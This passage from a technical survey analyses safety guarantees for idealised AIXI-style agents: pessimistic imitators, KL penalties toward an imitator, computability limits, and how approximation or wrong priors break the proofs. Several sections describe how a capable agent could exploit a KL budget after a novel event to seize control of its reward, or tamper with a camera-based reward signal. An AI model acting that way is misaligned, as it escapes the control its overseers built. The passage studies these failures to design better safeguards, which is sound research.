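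With probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\tau)$, the true model stays among the leading models forever. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the mentor would be to take it. This also protects against a model that predicts well for years and then turns treacherous. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents this protection as the main attraction. A treacherous model can make the imitator ask for help, but can't make it take an action that the true model excludes.

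### How often the imitator asks

The limit on asking is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\tau)}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking tends to zero, though the imitator may go on asking forever at longer and longer intervals. Since $\alpha$ has to be well below $w(\tau)$, halving $w(\tau)$ makes the bound about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether they could improve it.

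In practice the imitator may ask far less often than the theorem's bound allows. In the paper's toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients. The employee sets each feature to "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the theorem's bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the imitator asked only about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

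The guarantee about bad events is much weaker than the toy result suggests. At each step, the imitator and the mentor together make an action at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as the mentor alone would, as long as the true model is among the leading ones. These factors can multiply over a long history. Cohen and colleagues prove that events which are unlikely enough under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator, provided that nothing in the world reacts to which of them chose an action. But with two actions, $w(\tau)=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.005$, the bound over the first thousand steps falls below 1 only for events that the mentor would cause with a probability of less than about $10^{-43{,}000}$, which in effect means events the mentor would never cause.

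### Closeness to an imitator

An imitator also can't do much better than its mentor. Developers of language models often compromise by training a network to predict human text, then training it further to earn reward, with a penalty (usually a KL divergence) for departing from the original network's behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether this penalty would restrain a very capable agent if the original network were an ideal Bayesian imitator.

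In their version, the agent maximises a utility function $U$ within a fixed budget for its whole life:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\bar\tau)=\max_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o)\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\bar\tau(a\mid o)}\le b .$$

Here $a$ and $o$ stand for whole sequences of future actions and observations, and $b$ is a number of bits. If the agent always does something that the imitator would do one time in a thousand, this adds about 10 bits to the divergence. If the agent might do something that the imitator would never do, the divergence is infinite.

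An agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person being imitated. Suppose a mentor always places a coin tails up. An imitator that starts with a uniform prior over the mentor's chance of choosing heads, and has seen 98 tails, gives heads a probability of 1/100. The mentor's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the mentor, because the agent sometimes chooses heads and the mentor never does. An agent that was certain to choose heads next time would have a divergence of about 6.6 bits from the imitator.

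More data would help in this example. After a million tails, choosing heads once would count as a departure of about 20 bits. But the main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concerns new situations, where more data from familiar situations hardly helps.

### The price of changing course after a new event

Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, after a history $h$. The Bayesian imitator uses the universal prior over programs that might describe the mentor. For any value $v$ below the best that the agent could expect, the theorem states that some policy $\pi$ has an expected utility above $v$ and satisfies

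$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\bar\tau)<K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d .$$

The agent computes expected utility with its own mixture $\xi$ over environments, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that this mixture assigned to the observations so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for Bayes' rule, a search through plans and a few conditional statements. The bound doesn't depend on how safe the mentor's behaviour is or how many mentor actions the imitator has seen.

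The proof uses the same idea as the proof of the precedent theorem in the previous section. It starts with a short program for a policy $\pi^*$ that searches until it finds a plan worth more than $v$. For every model $\sigma$ of the mentor, another model $\sigma'$ behaves like $\sigma$ until $E$ happens and like $\pi^*$ afterwards. The program for $\sigma'$ is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the right-hand side of the inequality, so $\sigma'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\sigma$. The two models predict the same actions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data before then changes the ratio of their weights.

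Summed over all $\sigma$, models in which the mentor switches to maximising $U$ once $E$ has happened hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any course of action after $E$ at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi^*$ gives it, so switching to $\pi^*$ adds at most $\Delta$ bits to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. The total stays within this bound however long the agent follows $\pi^*$, because the imitator here treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the mentor. The longer the agent behaves like $\pi^*$, the higher the probability the imitator assigns to that behaviour continuing.

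The pessimistic agent in the previous section stopped because it imagined a hell after $E$, but here the agent can go ahead because it imagines a change in the mentor.

The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the hardest to interpret. The search program needs the number $v\,\xi(h)$ to determine when to stop, and $\xi(h)$ shrinks as the history grows. But the number can be rounded, because $v$ only has to be close to the best value. If the history contains a billion bits of surprise, about 50 bits plus a constant are enough to specify a suitable number to within 1 per cent. The term can therefore grow with experience, but only roughly as the logarithm of that surprise.

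The theorem doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 30 bits is too loose, because no ordinary programming language could express a search through plans in 30 bits, though some other undesirable policy might still fit. But a limit of 0.01 bits per step, which looks strict, adds up to 10,000 bits over a million steps, enough for a program of more than a kilobyte.

The theorem also doesn't show that the policy is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility requires something like seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to see this.

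### Simple new events never run out

The agent can wait for a suitable $E$. Divergences add up over time, so while the agent copies the imitator it adds nothing to the total, and it can use all the divergence it is allowed later. It needs only a utility function that doesn't require urgent action and a simple event that hasn't happened yet.

Such events always exist, since reaching a step number with a short description, such as $2^{40}$ or $10^{100}$, counts as one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More training data therefore barely increases the size of a safe budget. However, the proof doesn't limit how long that event takes to arrive, and a short-lived agent may never reach the next simple step number. The more practical worry is ordinary novelty. Cohen and colleagues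 point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

At these moments, an agent under a KL budget has the most freedom, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would give less protection. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Suppose the mentor chooses action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time, and never chooses C, which means seizing the reward signal. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 1. If the agent's policy may be at most 0.05 away from the mentor's, its best policy moves 5 percentage points of probability from A to C. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the mentor's actual policy would rule out C, because the mentor never chooses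 it.

The general theorem is that, under a total variation limit, the agent makes an action more likely only if the action is optimal for its utility function. If it made any other action more likely, it could move some of the added probability to an optimal action and raise its utility without increasing the total variation distance. Cohen and colleagues want limits for cases in which optimal behaviour is bad, so a total variation limit is the wrong kind even with a perfect imitation of the mentor.

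### Staying close to the pessimistic imitator

Their repair is to measure the divergence from the pessimistic imitator $\underline\tau$. If the true model is among the leading ones, then $\underline\tau(a\mid h)\le\tau(a\mid h)$ for every action, because a minimum can't exceed any of its members. Both quantities appear as denominators in a KL divergence, and a smaller denominator makes the divergence larger. Therefore

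$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\underline\tau)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\tau),$$

and every policy within $b$ bits of the pessimistic imitator is also within $b$ bits of the real mentor. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\tau)$, this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For it to hold throughout the agent's life, the weights must change only when the mentor acts, as they do in the 2021 paper. The models in which the mentor becomes a maximiser no longer help the agent, since the true model can veto whatever they propose. In the coin example, "always tails" is a leading model, so the agent can never choose heads.

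The drawback is that the agent sometimes declines to act. In the example of the unpaid bill, the minimum probabilities sum to 0.6, so any policy that always chooses an action itself uses at least $\log_2(1/0.6)\approx0.74$ bits on that step. If every step were like this one, a budget of 30 bits would last about 40 steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline, ideally so that a person can choose instead. They are encouraged by the bound on how often the pessimistic imitator asks for help. However, that bound covers the imitator acting alone, and an agent that pursues reward might more often reach situations where the models disagree.

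The budget also limits the agent's ability. With 20 bits, the agent can reliably follow a course of action that the mentor would follow one time in a million, which could be a large improvement if the mentor occasionally has brilliant ideas. Cohen and colleagues expect decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible. The same budget lets the agent amplify the mentor's rare mistakes. With only 10 bits, it could have about a 37 per cent chance of causing something that the mentor would cause one time in a billion. A finite budget completely rules out only what the mentor would never do.

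In a forum thread about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answers that if past rewards are a good guide to reward in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a good guide to normal behaviour there too. The reply is that past rewards may be a useful guide in more situations than past behaviour is. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to take, or even understand, the steps that led to it. The repaired agent would have to refuse such steps unless the mentor had some chance of taking them.

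### Whether an ideal imitator is the right model

No developer has an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a trained network needn't contain anything like the models $\sigma'$. The network might give a sudden change of behaviour after a new event far less probability than $2^{-\Delta}$, in which case a KL penalty would restrain the agent more than the theorem suggests. Cohen and colleagues accept that their imitator is unrealistic, but reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so the penalty's failure with this imitator is a warning about networks that become more careful and open-minded.

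This reply has some merit, because before $E$ happens nobody has data on what the mentor does afterwards. A network that gave almost no probability to a change would be going beyond its evidence, and the extra safety would come from overconfidence that better training might remove. But the reply is about what happens as networks improve, and it doesn't show that any existing network is close enough to the ideal for the theorem to matter. Cohen and colleagues also tested parts of the argument on a language model and found that an agent with a small KL budget switched to a simple, undesirable behaviour.

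The earlier objection about short training episodes also applies to the plans of AIXI Labs, an organisation that hopes to adapt cautious variants of AIXI to language models. Short episodes leave an agent little time to wait for a new event, though an episode can also begin in a new situation.

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, defends the comparison more generally. It describes pretrained networks as close to black-box predictors, which is how the theory treats them, but concedes that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, at best. It suggests that detecting unfamiliar inputs might approximate pessimism. The repair, however, needs a set of models that includes one accurate enough to veto what the mentor would never do. An ensemble of networks is an obvious candidate, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse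 one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

Developers can also build the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model for language models to give cautious scores. Removing the KL penalty made a policy perform much worse when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but better when it was trained with the pessimistic one, even though it then ended up far from the original network. Distance from the original network is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when the danger is a flawed score. A cautious score would protect less against an agent that could replace the score with a number it chose.

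## Which proofs survive approximate computation

Most of the guarantees in the previous sections are about agents that weigh their hypotheses and choose their plans exactly. A real machine can only approximate both, so the first question is how closely any program can approximate AIXI.

### How far AIXI is from a program

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practice unless it is at least limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge to its value. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but nobody can tell how good that guess is. If a quantity is not limit computable, an ordinary computer can't even approach it without an oracle that reveals whether any given program ever halts.

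No version of AIXI is computable. If one were, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give no reward while the agent acts as the copy does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would learn that following its own policy yields no reward. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below its prior weight $w$, so AIXI would value deviating at $w$ or more. It would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

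One obstacle to limit computability is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Given an infinite list of programs, suppose the left door pays 1 at every step and the right door pays the same, minus $2^{-i}$ for each program $i$ that never halts. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the right door must choose it exactly when every program on the list halts, and no algorithm that can revise its guesses settles on the correct answer for all such lists.

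An agent that only needs to come within 0.001 of the best value can ignore every program after the tenth, because ignoring them lowers its value by at most $2^{-10}$. It assumes that each of the first ten programs will run forever and corrects itself whenever one halts. After at most ten corrections its guess is right, though it may never be able to tell that it has made the last one. Similarly, Leike and Hutter prove that an $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, whose value is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the mixture, is limit computable. The tolerance can also shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate.

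The other obstacle was Hutter's original definition of value, which counted only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then zero reward forever. Under the original definition, the second action has the higher value. Counting every reward the agent receives fixes this and also makes the agent easier to compute.

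| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, which knows its environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | At most one level higher | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | At most two levels higher | At most one level higher |

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, say in summary that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof covers only the original definition with a specially chosen universal machine. For the version that counts every reward, they prove that AIXI is incomputable on every machine and no harder to compute than the table indicates.

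With enough computing time, the guessing program will get any particular AIXI decision nearly right, but there is no way to calculate how much time is enough. If there were, an agent could run the program for that long before each decision, and that agent would be computable. The argument about the copy rules out any computable agent whose error shrinks to zero. The guesses can also get worse before they get better, because the value is a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate only from below. Since the agent has to act at some point, it may act on a bad guess, and one such decision can break a safety guarantee meant to cover its whole lifetime.

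Some performance theorems survive approximation. Leike and Hutter replace the exact plans of BayesExp, the agent that explores in bursts, with plans that are within a shrinking tolerance of the best. They prove that the resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal. But the theorem about trying everything then applies to it too, so it eventually takes whatever action is fatal, unless it first loses the ability to.

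### A computable agent with an enormous bill

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Hutter rejects the obvious approach of keeping only environments with short, fast programs and searching through every possible plan, because the resulting agent would be guaranteed to beat only other brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

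His alternative, AIXI*tl*, searches over whole agents. It limits program length to $l$ bits, computing time to $t$ units per step, and proof length to $l_P$ bits.

1. Before the first step, it checks every string of $l_P$ bits to see whether it proves that some program never overstates its own value under AIXI's mixture.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than $l$ bits.
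3. At each step, it runs all of them for time $t$. Each proposes an action and claims a value for it, and a program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent a program from being selected on an inflated claim. Each step takes computation time of order $2^l\,t$, after a setup of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$. If $l$ is 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, and each program gets a microsecond, one step takes about $4\times10^{16}$ years. The setup takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Hutter mentions another construction that removes the factor $2^l$ but requires an even larger fixed amount of computation.

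Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* always claims at least as high a value as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem doesn't compare how well the programs actually perform. A trained neural network might choose excellent actions and still lose the vote, because nobody knows how to prove a high value for its choices. Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to behave more and more like AIXI as the three limits grow, but doesn't prove it.

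The safety theorems don't carry over automatically to AIXI*tl* either. Most of their proofs track the agent's weights on particular hypotheses about the world, but AIXI*tl* has only a collection of programs that propose actions, with no such weights, so each theorem would need a new proof.

### How model errors become value errors

A weaker guarantee would be that an agent with a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse. Suppose that after *every* history and action, the probabilities that the model $\hat\nu$ and the true environment $\mu$ give to any set of next percepts differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $D$ be the largest gap between its values in $\hat\nu$ and $\mu$ over all histories.

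Misjudging the next percept changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$, because whatever follows is worth between 0 and 1. Errors after that change it by at most $D$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore

$$D\le\varepsilon+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy according to the model and $\pi^*$ the best in the real world. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\mu}\ \ge\ V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat\nu}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ V^{\pi^*}_{\hat\nu}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ V^{\pi^*}_{\mu}-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

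The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ in the model. Each of the outer two steps adds one value error, so planning in the model loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of value.

With $\gamma=0.999$ and a per-step error of $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, values can be wrong by 0.1 and the plan can lose 0.2, a fifth of the whole reward range. The loss is this large because the agent looks about a thousand steps ahead and the errors add up.

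The bound on values is close to the best possible. For example, a robot on a mountain path earns 1 per step but has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of falling off, after which it earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.999$, a model that leaves out the drop gives the path a value of 1, but the true value is 0.91. With $\gamma=0.99999$, the model still gives 1, but the true value is only 0.09. The error bound is then 10, which doesn't restrict values between 0 and 1.

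A lifetime safety guarantee requires a much more accurate model than a value estimate does. Over $T$ steps, the chance that a given policy ever causes some event can differ between model and world by up to $T\varepsilon$. To keep this bound within one percentage point for a million steps, $\varepsilon$ must be at most $10^{-8}$. The robot with $\gamma=0.999$ has a value of 0.91, but its chance of still being on the path after a million steps is about $4\times10^{-44}$.

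The limit on lifetime prediction error doesn't close this gap. For Pinsker's inequality to turn it into a 1 per cent bound on lifetime risk, the limit would have to be below 0.0002, but it was 693 in the example of a world with a 1,000-bit program.

### A tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁵

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, prove a result of this kind for an agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. The agent sees the full state of the society and chooses from finitely many actions, but there may be infinitely many states. The reward combines the utilities of all citizens. They call a policy *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected discounted welfare is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable.

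They show that a computable policy of this kind exists if there is a world model $\hat p$ whose KL divergence from the true dynamics $p$ satisfies

$$\sup_{s,a}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)<\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}{8\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min})^2},$$

where utilities lie between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a utility range of 1, the right-hand side is $1.25\times10^{-15}$. By Pinsker's inequality, a model this good never misjudges the probability of any set of next states by more than about $2.5\times10^{-8}$.

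This severity comes partly from the scale. Berdoz and Wattenhofer add up discounted welfare without normalising it, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the total has a range of 100, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is only a thousandth of that range. Accepting a loss of a tenth of the range raises the tolerance to about $10^{-11}$. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. For the original $\varepsilon$, the simpler bound above would allow a divergence of about $5\times10^{-11}$ if the agent planned perfectly in its model.

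Berdoz and Wattenhofer's own planner tries every action in the model, samples some possible next states, and repeats this from each of them up to a fixed depth. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, which is what they mean by "computable", but it grows exponentially with depth. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent must look 688 steps ahead before the remaining welfare is worth less than 0.1. Even with two actions and one sample for each, that takes about $10^{207}$ calls to the model.

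Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that the accuracy condition is hard to meet, so they also offer a weaker property. They restrict any given black-box policy to actions after which, with high probability, the best achievable expected future welfare is at least some level $\omega$. This prevents the agent from destroying a society's prospects but doesn't require it to realise them. A government could keep everyone poor indefinitely, as long as a better one could still repair the damage. The restriction also requires someone to know in advance what each action might do, and they say that nobody could vouch for an agent whose actions have unknown consequences.

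### Accuracy about roads not taken

These bounds need a model that is accurate after every history, or for every state and action, which learning doesn't provide. On-policy convergence makes the agent's estimate of $V^{\hat\pi}_{\mu}$, the value of what it actually does, accurate. The comparison with $\pi^*$ also requires the model to be accurate about a policy the agent may never follow. Apart from the bound on on-policy prediction error, Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments.

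The consequences depend on whether the model underrates or overrates an untried alternative. If the model underrates it, the agent may never try it and so never discover the mistake, like the short-sighted agent that kept pressing button A. If the agent earns 0.6 per step and its model assigns 0.9 to a fatal alternative, the agent tries the alternative and learns of the mistake too late.

Planning makes the dangerous kind of mistake more likely, because a planner tends to select plans that its model overestimates. If 10,000 plans are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the plan that looks best will typically appear to be worth about 0.69, and searching more plans tends to increase this overestimate.

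Leike and Hutter cite a proof that an agent which seeks only information learns, by exploring, to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. In a world with traps, however, it may not survive this exploration. Demonstrations by a mentor are safer, but they provide evidence only about what the mentor does.

### Losing the hypothesis that the proof needs

A model can be accurate enough for good performance and still lack something a safety proof relies on. The precedent theorem, for example, depends on $\mu_E$, the hypothesis under which the event $E$ leads to hell, and $\mu_E$ might have only $2^{-30}$ times the weight of $\mu$, or about one billionth.

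A practical agent can't keep its whole class of hypotheses in memory, so it might draw a million samples from its current beliefs and plan with those. The chance that at least one of them is $\mu_E$ is less than 1 in 1,000, and raising it to 95 per cent would take about 3.2 billion samples. More experience doesn't help, because the ratio of the two weights stays fixed until $E$ happens.

Suppose the agent's routine is worth 0.6 under every hypothesis, and a new scheme that would cause $E$ is worth 0 under $\mu_E$ and 0.9 under every other hypothesis.

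| How the agent values a plan | Routine | New scheme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all hypotheses | 0.6 | 0.9, minus about a billionth | Scheme |
| Average over a million samples | 0.6 | 0.9 | Scheme |
| Worst case, with $\mu_E$ included | 0.6 | 0 | Routine |
| Worst case over a million samples | 0.6 | 0.9, almost always | Scheme |

Sampling can preserve performance because it hardly changes the average, but it completely changes the worst case. Testing the agent's predictions before $E$ would not reveal this, because leaving out $\mu_E$ doesn't change them.

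The example slightly overstates the problem, because a new action usually causes several simple events, each with its own threat of hell. If all the threats against the scheme together had a millionth of the weight, a million samples would include at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, which is still far less protection than the theorem guarantees.

The Golden Handcuffs agent averages over its hypotheses instead of taking the worst case, but it has the same problem. Suppose a disaster with reward $-L$ per step has probability $2^{-30}$, and $L=2^{31}$. The disaster lowers the agent's expected value by about 2, which is enough to make it hand control to a mentor. If the agent estimates that value from a million samples, the disaster is missing from them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The estimate is then too high, and the agent keeps control when it should hand over. In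 the rare cases when the disaster appears once, the estimate drops by more than 2,000, which is why it is still correct on average.

### Building the threats in

Designers could add the threats deliberately instead of relying on sampling to include them. Cohen and Hutter construct a complexity class, with limits on computing time and memory, that already contains these threats, but only for events that a program can recognise quickly.

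Computing the hypothesis $\mu_E$ up to step $t$ requires testing for $E$ about $t$ times, so each test can use only a fraction $1/t$ of the total time allowed. If the class is everything computable in polynomial time, this limit does not rule out any polynomial-time test, because running such a test $t$ times still takes polynomial time. The benefit of limiting computation time is that the agent considers only hypotheses that a computer can run.

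Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that goes through the hypotheses in order of prior weight and multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the history. A hypothesis the algorithm hasn't reached might have predicted the history perfectly, so the algorithm can stop only when the remaining prior weights are small compared with the products it has already computed. If each percept contains one bit of pure chance, then after 1,000 steps even the true environment's product has shrunk by a factor of $2^{1000}$. The algorithm must therefore examine every hypothesis with a prior weight above roughly $2^{-1000}$, and this threshold falls with every further step.

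Planning takes just as much computation. To estimate values within 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$, the algorithm considers every sequence of actions and percepts for the next 459 steps. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are about $10^{276}$ of these. Cohen and Hutter accept that their guarantee requires an intractable algorithm, and hope that good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning will eventually make something like it practical. Ebtekar and Cohen say that the same restriction would make a version of the Golden Handcuffs agent computable but still very slow.

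Cutting off the planning horizon doesn't by itself weaken the safety argument. Under $\mu_E$, a plan that immediately causes $E$ earns 0 at every later step, so it still scores exactly 0 over 459 steps. Approximate maximisation is riskier. If the best alternative has a worst-case value of 0.005 and the planner accepts any plan within 0.01 of the best, it could choose a plan that causes $E$. The agent could avoid this by calling the mentor whenever the best worst-case value falls below the planner's tolerance.

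An agent could also measure novelty directly. The Golden Handcuffs proof relies on short programs that halt exactly now, and the agent could search for these instead of waiting for a sample to include one. To check every program of up to 30 bits, it would have to run about two billion bit strings along its history, each with a time limit. It would miss any program that needs longer, so this method also protects only against events that are quick to recognise and simple to describe.

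### What each theorem loses

The main results differ in how much they depend on exact computation. The table does not cover the separate problem that arises when the true environment is not among the hypotheses.

| Result | What the proof leans on | What approximation breaks | Partial rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns the value of its own policy | Positive weight on the true environment | Pruning may discard that environment | Any smaller mixture that keeps it has a similar guarantee |
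| Exploring agents approach the best achievable value | Near-optimal plans and endless exploration | No computable deterministic agent achieves this in all computable environments | Shrinking tolerances give a limit-computable agent |
| Such agents eventually try everything, including what is fatal | Good performance in every computable environment, however contrived | An agent that ignores contrived environments need not try everything | None needed for safety, but the agent gives up asymptotic optimality |
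| A realistic agent keeps its original goal | Exact optimality and knowledge of what each rewrite does | The agent may accept a rewrite that costs less than its tolerance, then another | Tolerances that shrink fast enough to keep the total loss small |
| Q-learning is safely interruptible | A finite world without traps, and enough exploration | The proof doesn't cover values estimated by a neural network | The learning rule itself is already computable |
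| The boxed agent loses interest in outside power | Finding the hypothesis with the highest weight, under a severe memory penalty | An incomplete search may settle on a hypothesis that values outside power | The door still ends the episode, whatever the agent believes |
| A pessimistic agent respects precedent | A threat of hell with a tiny weight | Sampling or pruning removes the threat | Restricting events to a complexity class and building the threats in |
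| The Golden Handcuffs agent leaves new events to mentors | A small probability of an enormous loss | Samples almost always miss the loss | A time-limited search for short programs that halt now |
| A pessimistic imitator doesn't act where the mentor never would | The true model of the mentor stays among the leading ones | Without that model, nothing vetoes the action | Long demonstrations, which usually raise its weight |
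| An agent with a sane advisor has low regret | Finitely many hypotheses, one of them true | Pruning can remove the warning that an action may be a trap | Keeping every plausible hypothesis, with a weaker bound |
| A KL penalty fails to restrain an agent after a new event | Models in which the mentor suddenly changes, each with a tiny weight | A cruder imitator may give the change no probability, so the penalty forbids it | None needed for safety, though luck rather than design provides the protection |

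Approximation can therefore remove dangers as well as safeguards. But it barely weakens the argument that an agent would tamper with its reward. The card test required a weight of only about 1.5 per cent on the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera, and a million samples would contain roughly 15,000 copies of that hypothesis. An agent that plans from samples would therefore still have reason to hold up the card, although a pessimistic agent built the same way would probably lose its reason to avoid an unprecedented disaster.

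## What happens when the hypotheses or the prior are wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent's hypotheses initially include the true environment, even if sampling or pruning might later remove it. This assumption may not hold for an agent that runs on a real computer, because the world it has to predict contains that computer and often other agents as complex as itself.

### Why the agent's own world is missing

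Suppose a computable Bayesian agent predicts a stream of 0s and 1s from an opponent who has a copy of its program. At each step the opponent runs the copy to find which symbol the agent gives a higher probability, then plays the other one. The agent therefore never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, and after 100 steps it has given the whole sequence a probability of at most $2^{-100}$. If its prior had given this opponent a weight of $2^{-50}$, the probability of the sequence could never have fallen below $2^{-50}$. The same contradiction arises for any positive weight, so the opponent can't be among the agent's hypotheses, even though it is an ordinary program only slightly slower than the agent.

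AIXI avoids this opponent because no computer can run a copy of AIXI. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a predictor based on Solomonoff's prior either stays incomputable or gives up the guarantee that it converges in every computable world.

Competition naturally produces opponents who act to make an agent's predictions wrong. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to mapping a road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove the map wrong. Two players who try to predict each other by simulation get stuck, because each simulation would have to contain the other.

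Small classes of hypotheses can avoid the problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in this class, so each player's hypotheses include what the other really does. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

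In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a pattern inside a world, such as Conway's Game of Life, that can run any program. They prove that the agent's capacity always constrains it, so a bigger computer would not remove the constraint.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose people run a machine that fails on 5 per cent of uses. An agent watching them considers only two hypotheses, with equal prior weights. Under hypothesis A the machine fails on 1 per cent of uses, and under hypothesis B it fails on 20 per cent. Each failure multiplies the odds on A by $0.01/0.2=0.05$, and each success multiplies them by $0.99/0.8\approx1.24$. After 100 uses with 5 failures, the odds on A are about 190 to 1. After 1,000 uses with 50 failures, they are about $7\times10^{22}$ to 1.

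The agent is now practically certain of a rate that is five times too low. If A were true, the chance of 50 or more failures would be below 1 in $10^{18}$, so any statistician would reject A. The agent still favours A because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, and B fits even worse. More data makes the agent more confident in A without making its estimate more accurate.

This defeats the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which was meant never to underestimate the chance of harm. While B is among the leading theories, the guardrail estimates that chance at 20 per cent. With $\alpha=10^{-11}$, B drops out of the leading theories after about 480 uses, and the estimate falls to 1 per cent. A guardrail with a 2 per cent limit would then allow the machine to run, although the true risk is more than twice that limit.

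The agent's beliefs may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds performs a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, the odds are more likely than not to exceed 100 billion to one in favour of one hypothesis. The agent will eventually become just as sure of the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

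One guarantee holds even if every hypothesis is false: a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its class by at most a constant, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. AIXI therefore predicts about as well as any computable predictor could, even in an incomputable world. But Demski and Garrabrant know of no similar result about how well AIXI *acts* in such a world.

Some safety arguments hold even when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, although their theorems assume that it is. The Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a mentor before a simple new event because every hypothesis has a variant in which disaster follows that event. The proof compares each hypothesis with its own variant, so it works even if all of them are false. However, the agent loses its bound on how often it defers, because that bound is proportional to $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, which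 is infinite when the true environment $\mu$ has prior weight $w(\mu)=0$.

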